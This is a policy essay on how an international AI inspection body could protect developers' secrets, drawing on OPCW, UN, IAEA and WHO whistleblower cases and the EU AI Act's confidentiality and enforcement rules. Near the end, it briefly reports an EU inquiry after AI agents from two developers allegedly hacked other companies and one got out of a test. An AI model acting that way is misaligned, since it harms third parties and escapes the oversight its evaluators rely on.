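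The ILO tribunal, which would hear an OPCW inspector's appeal, is not bound by *Hunt*, but it also leaves the choice of penalty largely to the employer unless the penalty is disproportionate. An AI inspection body could make its penalties easier to defend by publishing a scale in advance. For example, someone who accidentally exposed a document and reported it within a day might receive a censure and more training, while someone who sold a secret would be dismissed and lose any deferred pay.

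The final ruling also came slowly, in June 2025, more than five years after Hunt spoke to the journalist in December 2019. Most of an AI developer's commercial secrets would lose their value in that time.

### Immunity and its waiver

An organisation can do little more by itself than dismiss staff or take away pay. Only a national court can send someone to prison, but international staff have immunity from national courts for their official acts, even after they leave. This immunity protects the organisation's work, since a government could otherwise jail an inspector for an unwelcome finding.

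The chemical weapons treaty lets the Director-General waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach. The OPCW policy adds that the organisation must have established that the person was responsible and that someone must have suffered damage as a result. The Director-General should consult in confidence about which country could act, and review whether the person's secrecy agreement would help in court. The employee can appeal against the waiver. No waiver over a breach of confidentiality is publicly known.

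The condition about responsibility protects inspectors from a government that wants revenge for a bad report. The condition about damage is harder to defend. If police caught an inspector trying to sell a copy of a model's weights before the buyer received it, the attempt would be very serious, but there might be no damage yet. As the policy is worded, the Director-General could not then consider a waiver. This may be a drafting mistake, because the same policy counts *potential* damage in assessing how serious a breach is. An AI body should allow a waiver for attempts.

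If an inspector is to be prosecuted for selling secrets, it is safer for the organisation to expressly waive immunity first. A prosecutor might persuade a court that no waiver is needed, because selling secrets is never an official act and so immunity doesn't cover it. But if national courts could decide this without asking the organisation, a hostile government could accuse any inspector of selling secrets and start a trial.

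Several countries might then have a claim to try the case. For example, a Brazilian inspector might learn a secret at a German plant, return to headquarters in the Netherlands and reveal it to a competitor while on holiday in Japan. Under the OPCW policy, a state with "applicable jurisdiction" should start proceedings if the Director-General or the injured state asks, but each state decides whether its own law applies.

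The *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, recommended further study of how national courts would act after a waiver of immunity, including what to do if several had jurisdiction. The 2017 version of the OPCW's confidentiality policy still provides only that member states may consider an arrangement for a consistent response.

### When no national offence fits

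Even after a waiver, a staff member can be prosecuted only if a law makes the disclosure a crime. Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2016), an official who records or discloses confidential information about someone else's affairs without a permitted purpose can go to prison for two years. The act applies this offence to Australian officials, consultants and the national inspectors who enforce it, but does not list OPCW inspectors.

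The original version of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1994) stopped there. Parliament later extended the offence to anyone who receives information from an Australian official, if the official specifies that it is confidential under the act. This might cover an OPCW inspector who attended a briefing, but not one who learned the same fact from a control panel. Read literally, the extended offence also bans the recipient from making any record, even for inspection work, so an official who invoked it against an inspector would stop the inspector from taking notes for a legitimate report.

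Another problem is that the original act applies to conduct abroad only if the person is an Australian citizen or is aboard an Australian ship or aircraft. If a foreign inspector visited a plant near Melbourne and leaked its secrets from The Hague, the secrecy section would probably not apply, even after a waiver.

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (1996) restricts disclosure of information about a particular business that someone obtained under the act or the treaty, whatever that person's job, for as long as the business continues. This works better for inspectors than a rule based on job, because nobody has to fit them into a list of national officials.

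General laws against stealing trade secrets can fill some of the gaps. In the United States, the maximum sentence for an individual is ten years, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But these laws require proof of intent, so they would not apply to an inspector who carelessly left a laptop unlocked.

If the person lives in a state outside the treaty, the OPCW can only ask that state to help, and the Director-General needs permission from the Executive Council or the Conference of member states to do so. Few states are outside the chemical weapons treaty, so this gap is small. It would be much larger for an AI treaty that began with a few countries, especially if a country outside it had a large AI industry and wanted to hire former inspectors.

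A trial can also spread the secret. To protect information about chemical technology, Australian courts can exclude the public, ban reporting and restrict access to the court file. Breaking such an order carries up to two years in prison. An AI treaty could require every member state to give its courts these powers, since a company might otherwise prefer letting a leaker go free to explaining its method in open court.

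### Who pays the company

Under the OPCW annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" committed by members of its Secretariat, and the Confidentiality Commission cannot order it to pay.

There is a practical case for this exclusion. The OPCW's annual budget is less than €100 million, most of it from member states, and a single large award could stop inspections. Countries with little chemical industry would also help compensate foreign companies far richer than themselves. But the organisation chooses, trains and supervises its staff, so it is better placed than the company to prevent a leak, and it has less financial reason to do so if it never pays compensation.

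The journal article *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* examines whether this exclusion of liability departs from general international law. It appears to, because an international organisation is normally responsible for what its staff do in their official functions, although states can agree on a special rule by treaty, as they did here. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, has no such exclusion and leaves most damage claims between the state and the agency to be settled under international law.

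The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention never settled who should pay those harmed by a breach. By June 1995, the expert group on confidentiality had received no further proposals on compensation, and it asked governments and the Secretariat to study the question. The OPCW policy now leaves compensation to national law or to separate agreements with member states.

US law is generous to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets a company sue the US government if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to taking its property without just compensation. The company can also sue for damages over other wrongs by inspectors, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity in either case.

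A company claiming that its property was taken must give the government a year's notice, during which the government must seek redress through diplomacy and other remedies. In court, the company must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that inspectors divulged or took its proprietary information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. The judge considers the information's value and significance, how available it already was, whether it involved patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

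The timing of a rival's discovery could mislead a court in an AI case. Suppose that for every 100 inspections, about 30 are followed within a year by a rival independently discovering the developer's method, and one is followed by an inspector leaking it. The government would have great difficulty disproving the 30 false claims of a leak, because the evidence would be in the rivals' private research records, often in another country. A court should look for further evidence, such as an access log showing that an inspector saw the method.

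The US government can try to recover what it pays by suing a foreign state that directed one of its nationals on the inspection team and then refused to cover the cost. Companies can also sue foreign competitors that acquired or used their property as a result of an inspector's wrongdoing. These company suits do not require a waiver of immunity, because the competitors do not have an inspector's immunity.

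The act also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct has made the government liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped or induced an unauthorised disclosure of American business secrets. Some of these sanctions, such as the ban on buying American weapons or landing a private aircraft in the United States, would barely affect an individual, but frozen assets and a ban on American bank loans would hurt. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces sanctions for at least five years, though the president can waive them on national security grounds. The sanctions can be suspended if full compensation is paid.

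A separate provision bars a foreign inspector from the United States if a wilful leak caused an American loss for which the government was liable. The ban extends to the inspector's spouse and minor children, but an American inspector would not face it. For an AI engineer, losing access to the American job market could be worse than losing an inspector's salary.

These sanctions can be unfair to inspectors. They can follow from a case between a company and the US government that the government loses because it could not disprove the claim. An inspector who was not a party to that case could lose access to property for ten years, even if no one has proved misconduct to the ILO tribunal's standard. Before any state imposes personal sanctions, an AI treaty should require a separate finding against the inspector, with a chance to answer it.

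**Australia** gives companies much less. Under section 103 of its act, nothing in the act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do when they implement the treaty there. A company could still bring a claim under another law, but it would have to find one that applied. The act does provide compensation if carelessness damages a company's electronic equipment during an inspection, but not if an inspector memorises what is stored on it.

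Australia's secrecy rules may also weaken a company's claim for damages against a competitor. A court cannot compel officials to disclose confidential information they learned under the act, except for the purposes of the act or a prosecution under it, so the company might be unable to get testimony from an official who watched the inspector learn the secret.

### Would the penalties deter an AI inspector?

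Someone who weighs only money will keep a secret if

chance of detection × cost of the penalty > gain from disclosure.

If an inspector had a 20% chance of being caught and the penalty would cost them $150,000 (both figures are invented), the expected cost of a breach would be 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000. A bribe of $20,000 would not be worth taking, but one of $40,000 would.

This calculation assumes that detection always leads to punishment. But an organisation may know roughly what happened and still be unable to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If it could prove only half of the breaches it detected, the expected cost would fall to $15,000.

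AI inspectors are harder to deter because they have better alternatives. An inspector earning $130,000 might find a $500,000 job at an AI developer soon after dismissal. Unless the breach damaged their reputation, dismissal could leave them richer. A rival developer might also offer an inspector $2 million for a valuable training method. A $150,000 penalty would not outweigh that offer even if detection were certain. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million.

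The table shows what a stronger package might achieve. It assumes that the inspector would forfeit $350,000 in deferred pay and give up $5 million to avoid prison, and that a quarter of detected breaches lead to a prison sentence. All these figures are illustrative.

| Package | Chance of detection | Expected cost to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $150,000 | 20% | $30,000 |
| The same, plus loss of deferred pay | 20% | $100,000 |
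| The same, with better tracing of leaks | 40% | $200,000 |
| The same, plus the risk of prison | 40% | $700,000 |

Prison makes the largest difference, which is a reason to fix the rules on waiver and national offences. Better detection also helps, because it makes every penalty more likely. But even all the measures combined would not outweigh a $2 million offer.

Punishing the buyer may be more effective. If a developer expected to earn $50 million from a stolen method and had a 20% chance of being caught, a fine above $250 million would outweigh the gain. A large developer could pay that much, whereas no court could collect $10 million from an ordinary inspector. The fine should also apply to a company that hires an inspector and knowingly uses secrets from a site they inspected, since the company can get those secrets without buying them. An employer that had to document where its new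 methods came from would have a reason to keep former inspectors away from projects that resembled what they had inspected.

The calculation fits people who sell secrets better than people who leak for other reasons. Someone who believes the public is in danger may accept a large personal loss. A careless inspector gains nothing from the mistake and may not think about the penalty. Harsh punishment for carelessness could even encourage staff to hide their mistakes.

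### Designs for an AI inspection body

No penalty will prevent every leak, so an AI treaty would still have to decide who pays for the damage. If the treaty copied the OPCW's exclusion of liability, the inspection body would have no liability to insure, but a developer could insure itself against a leak. If there were a 1% chance each year of a leak that cost the developer $1 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, nearly as much as the salaries of 100 inspectors. The premium would be higher, because the insurer would add its own costs and profit.

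Insurers would also have little past experience to help them estimate the risk. They might ask for details of the secrets and how they are protected, which would increase the number of people who could leak that information. A theft from the inspection body's archive could lead every insured developer to claim at once. Insurance would work better for smaller costs that are easy to measure, such as replacing compromised security equipment, paying lawyers and notifying customers whose data had been exposed.

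A compensation fund could spread the larger losses. In oil shipping, companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund that compensates people harmed by tanker spills, up to a limit. If six AI developers each paid $20 million a year into a similar fund, it would hold $600 million after five years, ignoring interest and claims. It would still need a limit on payouts, because one set of stolen weights might be worth more than $600 million.

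Valuing the loss would be difficult. The cost of training a model is easy to document but may be far more or less than the developer loses when a rival obtains a copy. For an algorithmic insight, the fund might estimate how much computing the method saved and how many months of advantage the owner lost. A schedule of fixed payments would be less accurate but faster, and would spare the developer from explaining the whole method to a panel of valuers. The fund should also reserve money for people whose private records leaked, because developers' claims could otherwise exhaust it.

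Compensation should require less proof than punishment. The fund could pay if the leak more likely than not came from the inspection body, whether or not the person responsible was identified. A developer whose secret was among files copied from the body's archive would qualify, even if investigators never found the thief. A similarity between the secret and a rival's later product would not be enough on its own.

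A uniform criminal offence would address the legal gaps that insurance and funds leave. Each member state would criminalise deliberate disclosure, attempted disclosure and private use of inspection secrets, including by former staff and people who knowingly receive them. It would apply the offence on its territory and to its citizens abroad, and would either try suspects in its custody or extradite them to a state that will try them. The chemical weapons treaty already requires states to apply their laws against banned weapons activity to their citizens abroad.

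Euratom, the European nuclear community, is a closer precedent because it employs its own inspectors. Article 194 of its founding treaty requires each member state to treat a breach of the community's secrecy rules as an offence under the state's own secrecy laws. The state must prosecute someone within its jurisdiction if another affected member state or the European Commission requests it. An AI treaty could adopt similar wording, but states would still have to agree on penalties and on how to treat people who report wrongdoing. The body would also have to waive immunity when the conditions for a waiver are met, or states could not prosecute the offence.

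An injured developer could get compensation most easily under state liability, because it could sue its own government in a familiar court. The government agreed to the inspections on the developer's behalf, so it should arguably bear the risk. But a small state might be unable to afford a large claim, and any government that expected to pay would be tempted to reject inspectors or restrict their access more than necessary.

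Making an inspector's home country pay for every leak would be worse. Its government would then want to supervise the inspector, and international inspectors are supposed to be free of such supervision. The country should pay only if it directed or encouraged the leak, which is close to the American rule for suing foreign states.

The inspected state could therefore pay its developer first and claim most of the money back from the common fund. If the state had to bear, say, the first 10% of each payment, it would have a reason to contest weak claims without being ruined by a strong one. The fund could then seek the money from the company that used the secret, since that company probably has much more money than the inspector who leaked it.

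## Giving staff a lawful way to report wrongdoing

An inspection body can use the same confidentiality rules to punish an inspector who sells a training method and one who reveals that a manager suppressed a finding. The OPCW's definition of a breach covers both because it applies regardless of motive. Secrecy that protects an honest developer can also hide an inspector who took bribes, or a danger to the public that only the inspectors have noticed. Staff who have no lawful way to report such problems must either keep quiet or leak, and those who leak have little reason to leave out trade secrets.

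### Who may report, and to whom

The main UN text is the Secretary-General's bulletin *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct*, issued in January 2017. The UN revised it that November, and *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) confirms the revised version still applies. The January text obliges staff to report breaches of the organisation's rules. It protects people who report in good faith, within six years of learning of the misconduct, and with evidence to support a reasonable belief that it occurred. It covered staff, interns and UN volunteers, and the UN's guide for staff, *Protection against retaliation*, now adds individual contractors and consultants. People covered by the policy report to the UN's internal oversight office or to the responsible official in their own department.

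The IAEA's *Whistle-blower Policy* (2021) requires staff to report fraud, corruption and other misconduct in the agency's programmes, and urges everyone else, including consultants, interns and suppliers, to do the same. Reports go to the director of internal oversight or to the human resources division. The director aims to finish a preliminary review within 45 working days.

The IAEA accepts anonymous reports, but anonymity gives little protection in a small inspection team. If five inspectors entered a data hall and one of them reports another for taking a bribe there, the accused has only four people to suspect. The agency must also show the accused the evidence before it imposes discipline, and the evidence may reveal who supplied it.

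The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits how the organisation handles confidential information and carries out internal investigations, according to its report for 2022 (OPCW 2024). It is less clear whether the OPCW would ever protect an employee who took a complaint outside the organisation. Its confidentiality policy makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

### When staff may go outside

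The UN's January 2017 text and the IAEA policy protect outside disclosure under almost identical conditions, all of which the person must meet:

1. The disclosure is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the organisation's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
2. The person cannot use the internal channels. This may be because they have grounds to expect retaliation from whoever would receive the report, or because someone would probably hide or destroy the evidence. It also applies if they have already reported the matter and have heard nothing in writing about its status for six months.
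3. The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the disclosure.

An organisation can easily satisfy the six-month rule. If it wrote to the person in the fifth month that the matter was under review, that would count as informing them of its status, even if nobody had worked on it. Six months is also a long time in AI. An AI inspection body could require a decision within 30 days and treat a letter without a decision as no answer.

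The UN bulletin protects disclosure outside the organization "notwithstanding" the staff regulation on confidentiality. The IAEA policy has no such wording, and as an internal policy it ranks below the agency's Statute, which forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. An IAEA inspector could therefore meet every condition for protection under the policy and still violate the Statute by disclosing such a secret. An AI treaty should itself contain an exception for protected disclosures, because a later staff policy might not be able to override its secrecy clause.

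Few people are likely to meet these conditions. Ernest Hunt, the UN pension fund officer, argued that he was a whistleblower, but the lower tribunal found in the United Nations' *UNDT/2024/056, Hunt* (2024) that he did not meet the criteria.

### Who decides whether there was retaliation

At the UN and the IAEA, an employee who suffers reprisals complains to an ethics office. The office first checks whether the employee did something the policy protects, such as reporting misconduct, and then whether there is a prima facie case that this contributed to the reprisals. If so, the internal oversight office investigates, and the burden of proof moves to management. The ethics office treats the act as retaliation unless there is clear and convincing evidence that management would have done the same thing anyway or did not mean to punish or intimidate the employee.

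This standard is generous to the employee, but most complaints fail before it applies. In 2025 the UN's Ethics Office completed 49 preliminary reviews and found a prima facie case in ten. It also received ten investigation reports, some on older cases, and found retaliation in five of them. The figures cannot show whether the other 39 complaints were weak or the test was too narrow.

A wrong decision at the first stage is harder to correct at the IAEA than at the UN. A UN employee can ask the alternate chair of the UN's Ethics Panel, a group of ethics chiefs from across the system, to review the case. The IAEA policy allows no appeal against the ethics chief's preliminary decision, though an employee can separately challenge the act that harmed them. The UN system's own inspectors, the Joint Inspection Unit (2018), called the lack of an independent appeal at this stage a significant deficiency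 in many organisations. A second review can change the outcome, as it did in 2025 when the panel's chair overturned four of the ten decisions he reviewed from ethics offices elsewhere in the UN system.

But management may not accept the second opinion. A United Nations case summary describes how the administration rejected an alternate chair's report that favoured a staff member. The appeals tribunal found the report legally flawed and ruled against her.

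The procedure is also slow. A UN complaint takes about six months if everyone meets the targets: 30 days for the preliminary review, 120 for the investigation and 30 for management's decision. The IAEA counts its 120 days as working days, so its procedure takes about seven and a half months. Both organisations can protect the complainant in the meantime, for example by suspending a transfer.

At the IAEA, the Director General makes the final decision on the ethics chief's recommendations, which is a conflict of interest if the complaint is about the Director General. The employee can appeal that decision, eventually to the ILO tribunal. An AI inspection body could send such complaints to the same outside investigators who handle leaks that criticise its head.

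### *Zambon v. WHO*

In February 2025, the ILO tribunal ruled on a case about an allegedly suppressed finding. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection organisations advocate for accountability in WHO whistleblower Zambon's case* recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) published a report on Italy's early response to Covid-19 in May 2020, then withdrew it within 24 hours. The report revealed that Italy had not updated its pandemic plan since 2006. Its author, the WHO official Francesco Zambon, alleged that an Assistant Director-General, Ranieri Guerra, had pressed him to write that Italy had updated the plan in 2016. Zambon refused. He saw a conflict of interest because Guerra had earlier held a senior post in Italy's health ministry.

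WHO said it withdrew the report because of inaccuracies in the text. According to an internal email quoted in Brussels Signal's *WHO withdrew critical Covid report at request of China and Italian government* (2025), WHO's China office had asked for the report's immediate removal. The ethics office refused to protect Zambon as a whistleblower, saying Guerra was not his direct supervisor, and Zambon resigned in March 2021.

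WHO's internal appeal board considered Zambon most likely entitled to whistleblower protection and recommended damages and legal fees, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, which five other organisations also signed. WHO still did not recognise him as a whistleblower.

In judgment No. 5000, the tribunal rejected Zambon's claim of retaliation. According to the organisations, it reasoned that he did not qualify for protection because he had a "personal interest" in his report. It found no evidence of retaliation, and treated an alleged threat of dismissal as irrelevant because it came before publication. It also held that Guerra had made allegedly defamatory remarks about Zambon in a personal capacity, but that WHO should have publicly distanced itself from them. It awarded Zambon 15,000 Swiss francs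 for that failure. Brussels Signal reports that the tribunal also ordered WHO to publish such a statement, an order the organisations do not mention.

The organisations, which had argued against WHO in the case, called the ruling regressive and warned that it would discourage others from reporting. Their submission, the Whistleblowing International Network's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), argued that WHO had misread its own definitions of a whistleblower and of retaliation, and that its policy fell short of international good practice. The tribunal accepted the brief but would not consider its criticism of WHO's whistleblower system, because Zambon had not raised those points himself. That refusal is defensible, since courts normally decide the dispute that the parties bring. The reasoning about personal interest is more worrying, if the organisations describe it correctly, because the person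 who knows that someone has tried to alter a finding is usually the person who wrote it.

An AI inspection body could prevent a similar result by stating in its policy that an inspector does not lose protection by writing the disputed report. The policy could also protect an inspector who refuses to change a finding. *Staff Rule 29 Whistleblower Reporting and Protection* (2025), from IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, offers a precedent because the acts it covers include refusing certain orders.

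Rules against retaliation also need careful wording on threats. The IAEA's definition of retaliation includes threats, but only those made because the person has already done something protected, such as filing a report. It might not cover a manager who threatens an inspector to stop them from filing one. WHO's new policy, *Preventing and Addressing Retaliation* (2023), took effect in July 2023 and applies to non-staff personnel as well as staff, but the events in Zambon's case came before it.

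### Recording a disagreement without a leak

Suppose an inspector thinks that a data centre's electricity use points to an undeclared training run, while the team leader attributes it to inefficient cooling. Neither has done anything wrong by disagreeing. It would be misconduct, however, for the leader to delete the meter readings so that nobody else could check them. In practice, disagreement and misconduct can be hard to tell apart, as they were in the Douma dispute, because leaving out evidence may be either sensible editing or suppression.

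Whistleblower policies protect reports of misconduct. According to the United Nations guide, disagreeing with management decisions is not a protected activity, although other rules may offer a remedy for reprisals. An inspector with an honest scientific objection therefore has a reason to present it as an accusation of misconduct. A manager who might have reconsidered a calculation then has to defend their own integrity.

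**A dissent annexed to the report** would let any member of the team challenge a finding as an ordinary part of the job, without having to prove that a colleague had behaved badly. They could add, say, two pages explaining which evidence they read differently and how their reading would change the finding. The annex would have the same classification as the report and go to the same recipients. The team leader could reply to it but not edit it.

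American intelligence agencies used this method in their classified estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in the estimate that it found the evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme unconvincing. The bureau was right, and its dissent reached Congress without a leak. But few members of Congress read the full estimate, and the public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes. An AI inspection body could reduce this problem by requiring the first page of every report to state whether anyone dissented and on what point.

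**A review by cleared outside experts** suits disputes that could change the finding. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for "differing professional opinions", a panel of people who took no part in the original decision examines an employee's objection. The employee can propose candidates for one seat on the panel. An AI inspection body could keep a list of vetted specialists and appoint three of them to read the file in a secure room. They would need to decide only whether the report had left out evidence that could change its conclusion, and whether a reasonable expert could reach that conclusion from the rest of the evidence.

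Someone could use either method to delay an unwelcome report. A government with influence over one inspector might have that inspector object to every finding against its companies. The body should therefore issue the report on its normal date with the dissent attached, and it could issue a correction if the experts later upheld the objection.

### Dangers outside the mandate

An AI inspector may also find a danger unrelated to the treaty or to misconduct by colleagues. For example, an inspector counting chips might notice that a developer has left the weights of a dangerous model on a server open to the internet. Under rules like the OPCW's, this would be incidental information, which the inspector may not record or pass on. The IAEA's whistleblower policy would not protect the inspector either, because it covers misconduct involving the agency's own programmes.

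Other professions that keep secrets have a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality. Since 2015, a directive has required American intelligence agencies that learn of a credible and specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone to warn the intended victim, though they can withhold how they found out. The directive allows exceptions, such as when a warning would unduly endanger the agency's sources.

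An AI inspector would usually first warn someone at the developer who can fix the problem. This reveals almost nothing, because the developer already owns the secret. The inspector would also tell the head of the inspection body, who could alert a national authority if the developer did not act within, say, 24 hours. The warning would identify the danger and what could stop it, without describing the model's design.

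A national authority may be the wrong recipient if the dangerous project belongs to its own country's military. An independent panel with security clearance could then hear the inspector's report and decide whom else to tell. A panel also helps an inspector who is unsure whether a danger is real, or whose superiors want to ignore it. But it adds people who know the secret. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, the invented figure used earlier, five panel members would add about a 12% chance of a leak over five years. The panel should therefore see only what it needs to judge the danger.

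| Route | What it protects | How someone could abuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn the developer, then a national authority | People in danger; most of the secret | Inspectors could search for unrelated faults; a government could demand details of a foreign company's model | Warn only of serious, specific dangers, and share only what helps to stop them |
| Disclosure to a cleared independent panel | The inspector; the secret, if the panel is small | Governments could appoint allies or stall; members could leak | Appoint members in advance and give them 72 hours to decide |
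| Disclosure to the public | People in danger when nobody with authority will act | The inspector could seek money or attention; attackers could use the details | Allow it only as a last resort, without payment or technical instructions |

The inspector should need stronger evidence to warn a larger audience. If a warning would prevent the harm, it is worth giving when

probability that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of the warning.

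Suppose an inspector suspects a danger that would cause $1 billion in harm. A private warning that costs the developer $1 million in engineers' time is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the danger is real. If going public would destroy $500 million in trade secrets, that chance would have to be above 50% to justify it. These figures are invented, and an inspector could estimate the real ones only roughly. Public disclosure is also irreversible, whereas the developer can go back to work after a mistaken private warning.

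The duty to warn would be more predictable if the treaty limited it to a short list of dangers, such as an imminent theft of weights or a model already helping someone to build a weapon. Inspectors would also not have to report minor faults such as weak passwords. If they could report any practice they disliked, developers might reasonably object that the duty turns every inspection into a general safety audit.

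### What AI whistleblower laws could contribute

The European Union's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report violations, and the directive has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. A worker may report to a public authority without first telling the employer. The directive also protects a worker who goes public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The worker does not have to wait if the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage.

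Both tests would improve on the UN's conditions. The deadline would have to be met by taking appropriate action, not by sending a letter about the report's status, and the risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to act quickly if someone is about to steal a model's weights. However, the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and an AI inspector would often handle such information.

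California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An inspection body could adopt the monthly updates, and it could use the words "specific and substantial" to help keep minor faults out of a duty to warn.

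The California law also stops developers from using contracts to prevent these reports. *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a drafting guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, likewise lists invalidating non-disclosure agreements as a protective measure. An inspector's secrecy agreement could similarly state that it does not apply to a report made through an approved channel.

Neither law would give inspectors much protection. California's covers developers' employees, and a national court normally could not order an international organisation to reinstate someone, because the organisation has immunity. Transparency International notes that UN staff have little or no recourse to national whistleblower systems and depend entirely on the UN's own. Even the EU has separate internal rules for its officials. The European Commission was revising its rules in 2026. Renouveau & Démocratie, a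 staff group, welcomed a European Parliament resolution that April, saying it confirmed the group's criticisms of whistleblower protection.

Engineers who want to tip off an inspector face a further gap in protection. SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities, but none of them is an international body, and the EU directive relies on authorities designated by the EU or its member states. An engineer who told an AI inspectorate about a hidden training run might therefore lack the protection they would have had if they had told a national regulator. An AI treaty could close this gap by requiring its member states to recognise the inspection body as an authority that workers may approach.

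## How AI laws and draft treaties handle inspectors' secrecy

Some officials already handle AI developers' secrets. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed a duty of confidentiality on the people who enforce it. In Britain and the United States, general rules for public employees cover staff at the government institutes that test advanced models. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would send inspectors into data centres. The EU rules cover more of the questions a leak would raise, partly because they rest on decades of law about civil servants. The most detailed draft treaty controls what inspectors can carry out of a building but has almost no rules on what they do after leaving the job.

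### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

*Article 78*, as the Future of Life Institute reprints it, binds the European Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify those products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. An outside engineer hired for a single test therefore owes the same duty as a permanent official. They must all respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, so as to protect five interests in particular:

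1. intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
2. the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
3. public and national security;
4. criminal and administrative proceedings;
5. classified information.

The first interest has an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The second covers the regulator's own secrets, such as the date of a surprise inspection.

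Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure it and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The OPCW's labels, by contrast, last indefinitely unless a state sets a limit. Prompt deletion leaves less data to steal, but it could also destroy records that an investigator would need if a secret surfaced a year later.

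The Act also contains a limited form of managed access. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only supervisors with the right security clearance may see them.

The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This rule does not mention international organisations, so an international AI inspection body might need its own agreement with the EU before the Commission could send it confidential files.

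Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 of the AI Act for favouring companies, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming secrecy. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because the Commission has since adopted procedural rules for them. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claims for each document in the case file and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object, and the Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision. An international body could copy this procedure to discourage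 developers from marking everything as secret.

### The Commission's powers over developers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it can also fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines do not apply to officials who leak confidential information.

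The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. But Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first test of the new powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls it an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and says lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A month later, Uuk (2026) wrote more cautiously in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the two companies. Their answers could be very sensitive, because explaining how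 an agent got out of a test also reveals weaknesses in the developer's security.

The procedural rules, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allow unusually deep access. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and any access the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

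Switching off the logs prevents a developer from learning the test questions and preparing its model for them. But if a training method later leaks, the logs that might have shown whether an evaluator was responsible will not exist, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own. An international body could let the machines record everything in encrypted form and give the key to a third party, who would release it only for a leak investigation.

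The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also appoint independent experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain proper security, and the Commission can end their appointment if they fail to protect secrets.

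The regulation does not restrict which jobs these experts take afterwards. It is stricter with outside lawyers and technical experts who work for a developer facing a fine. They may read the unredacted case file, which could contain competitors' secrets, but may use its contents only for the case and related proceedings. If one of them joins that developer or another company in the same markets during the investigation or the next three years, the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission, and the adviser must confirm that they no longer have access to the file. The same terms would suit the Commission's own experts, who may see far more of a developer's technology.

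### What EU officials owe

Permanent officials have older and stricter duties. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) forbids EU officials and other staff to disclose professional secrets, even after their duties end. The Staff Regulations repeat the duty in more detail. An employer can also turn it into a personal promise, as in the *Form 5.1 Confidentiality Declaration* (2019) of GUE/NGL, a left-wing group in the European Parliament. Signatories confirm that they know the rule against unauthorised disclosure and that it will still bind them after they leave.

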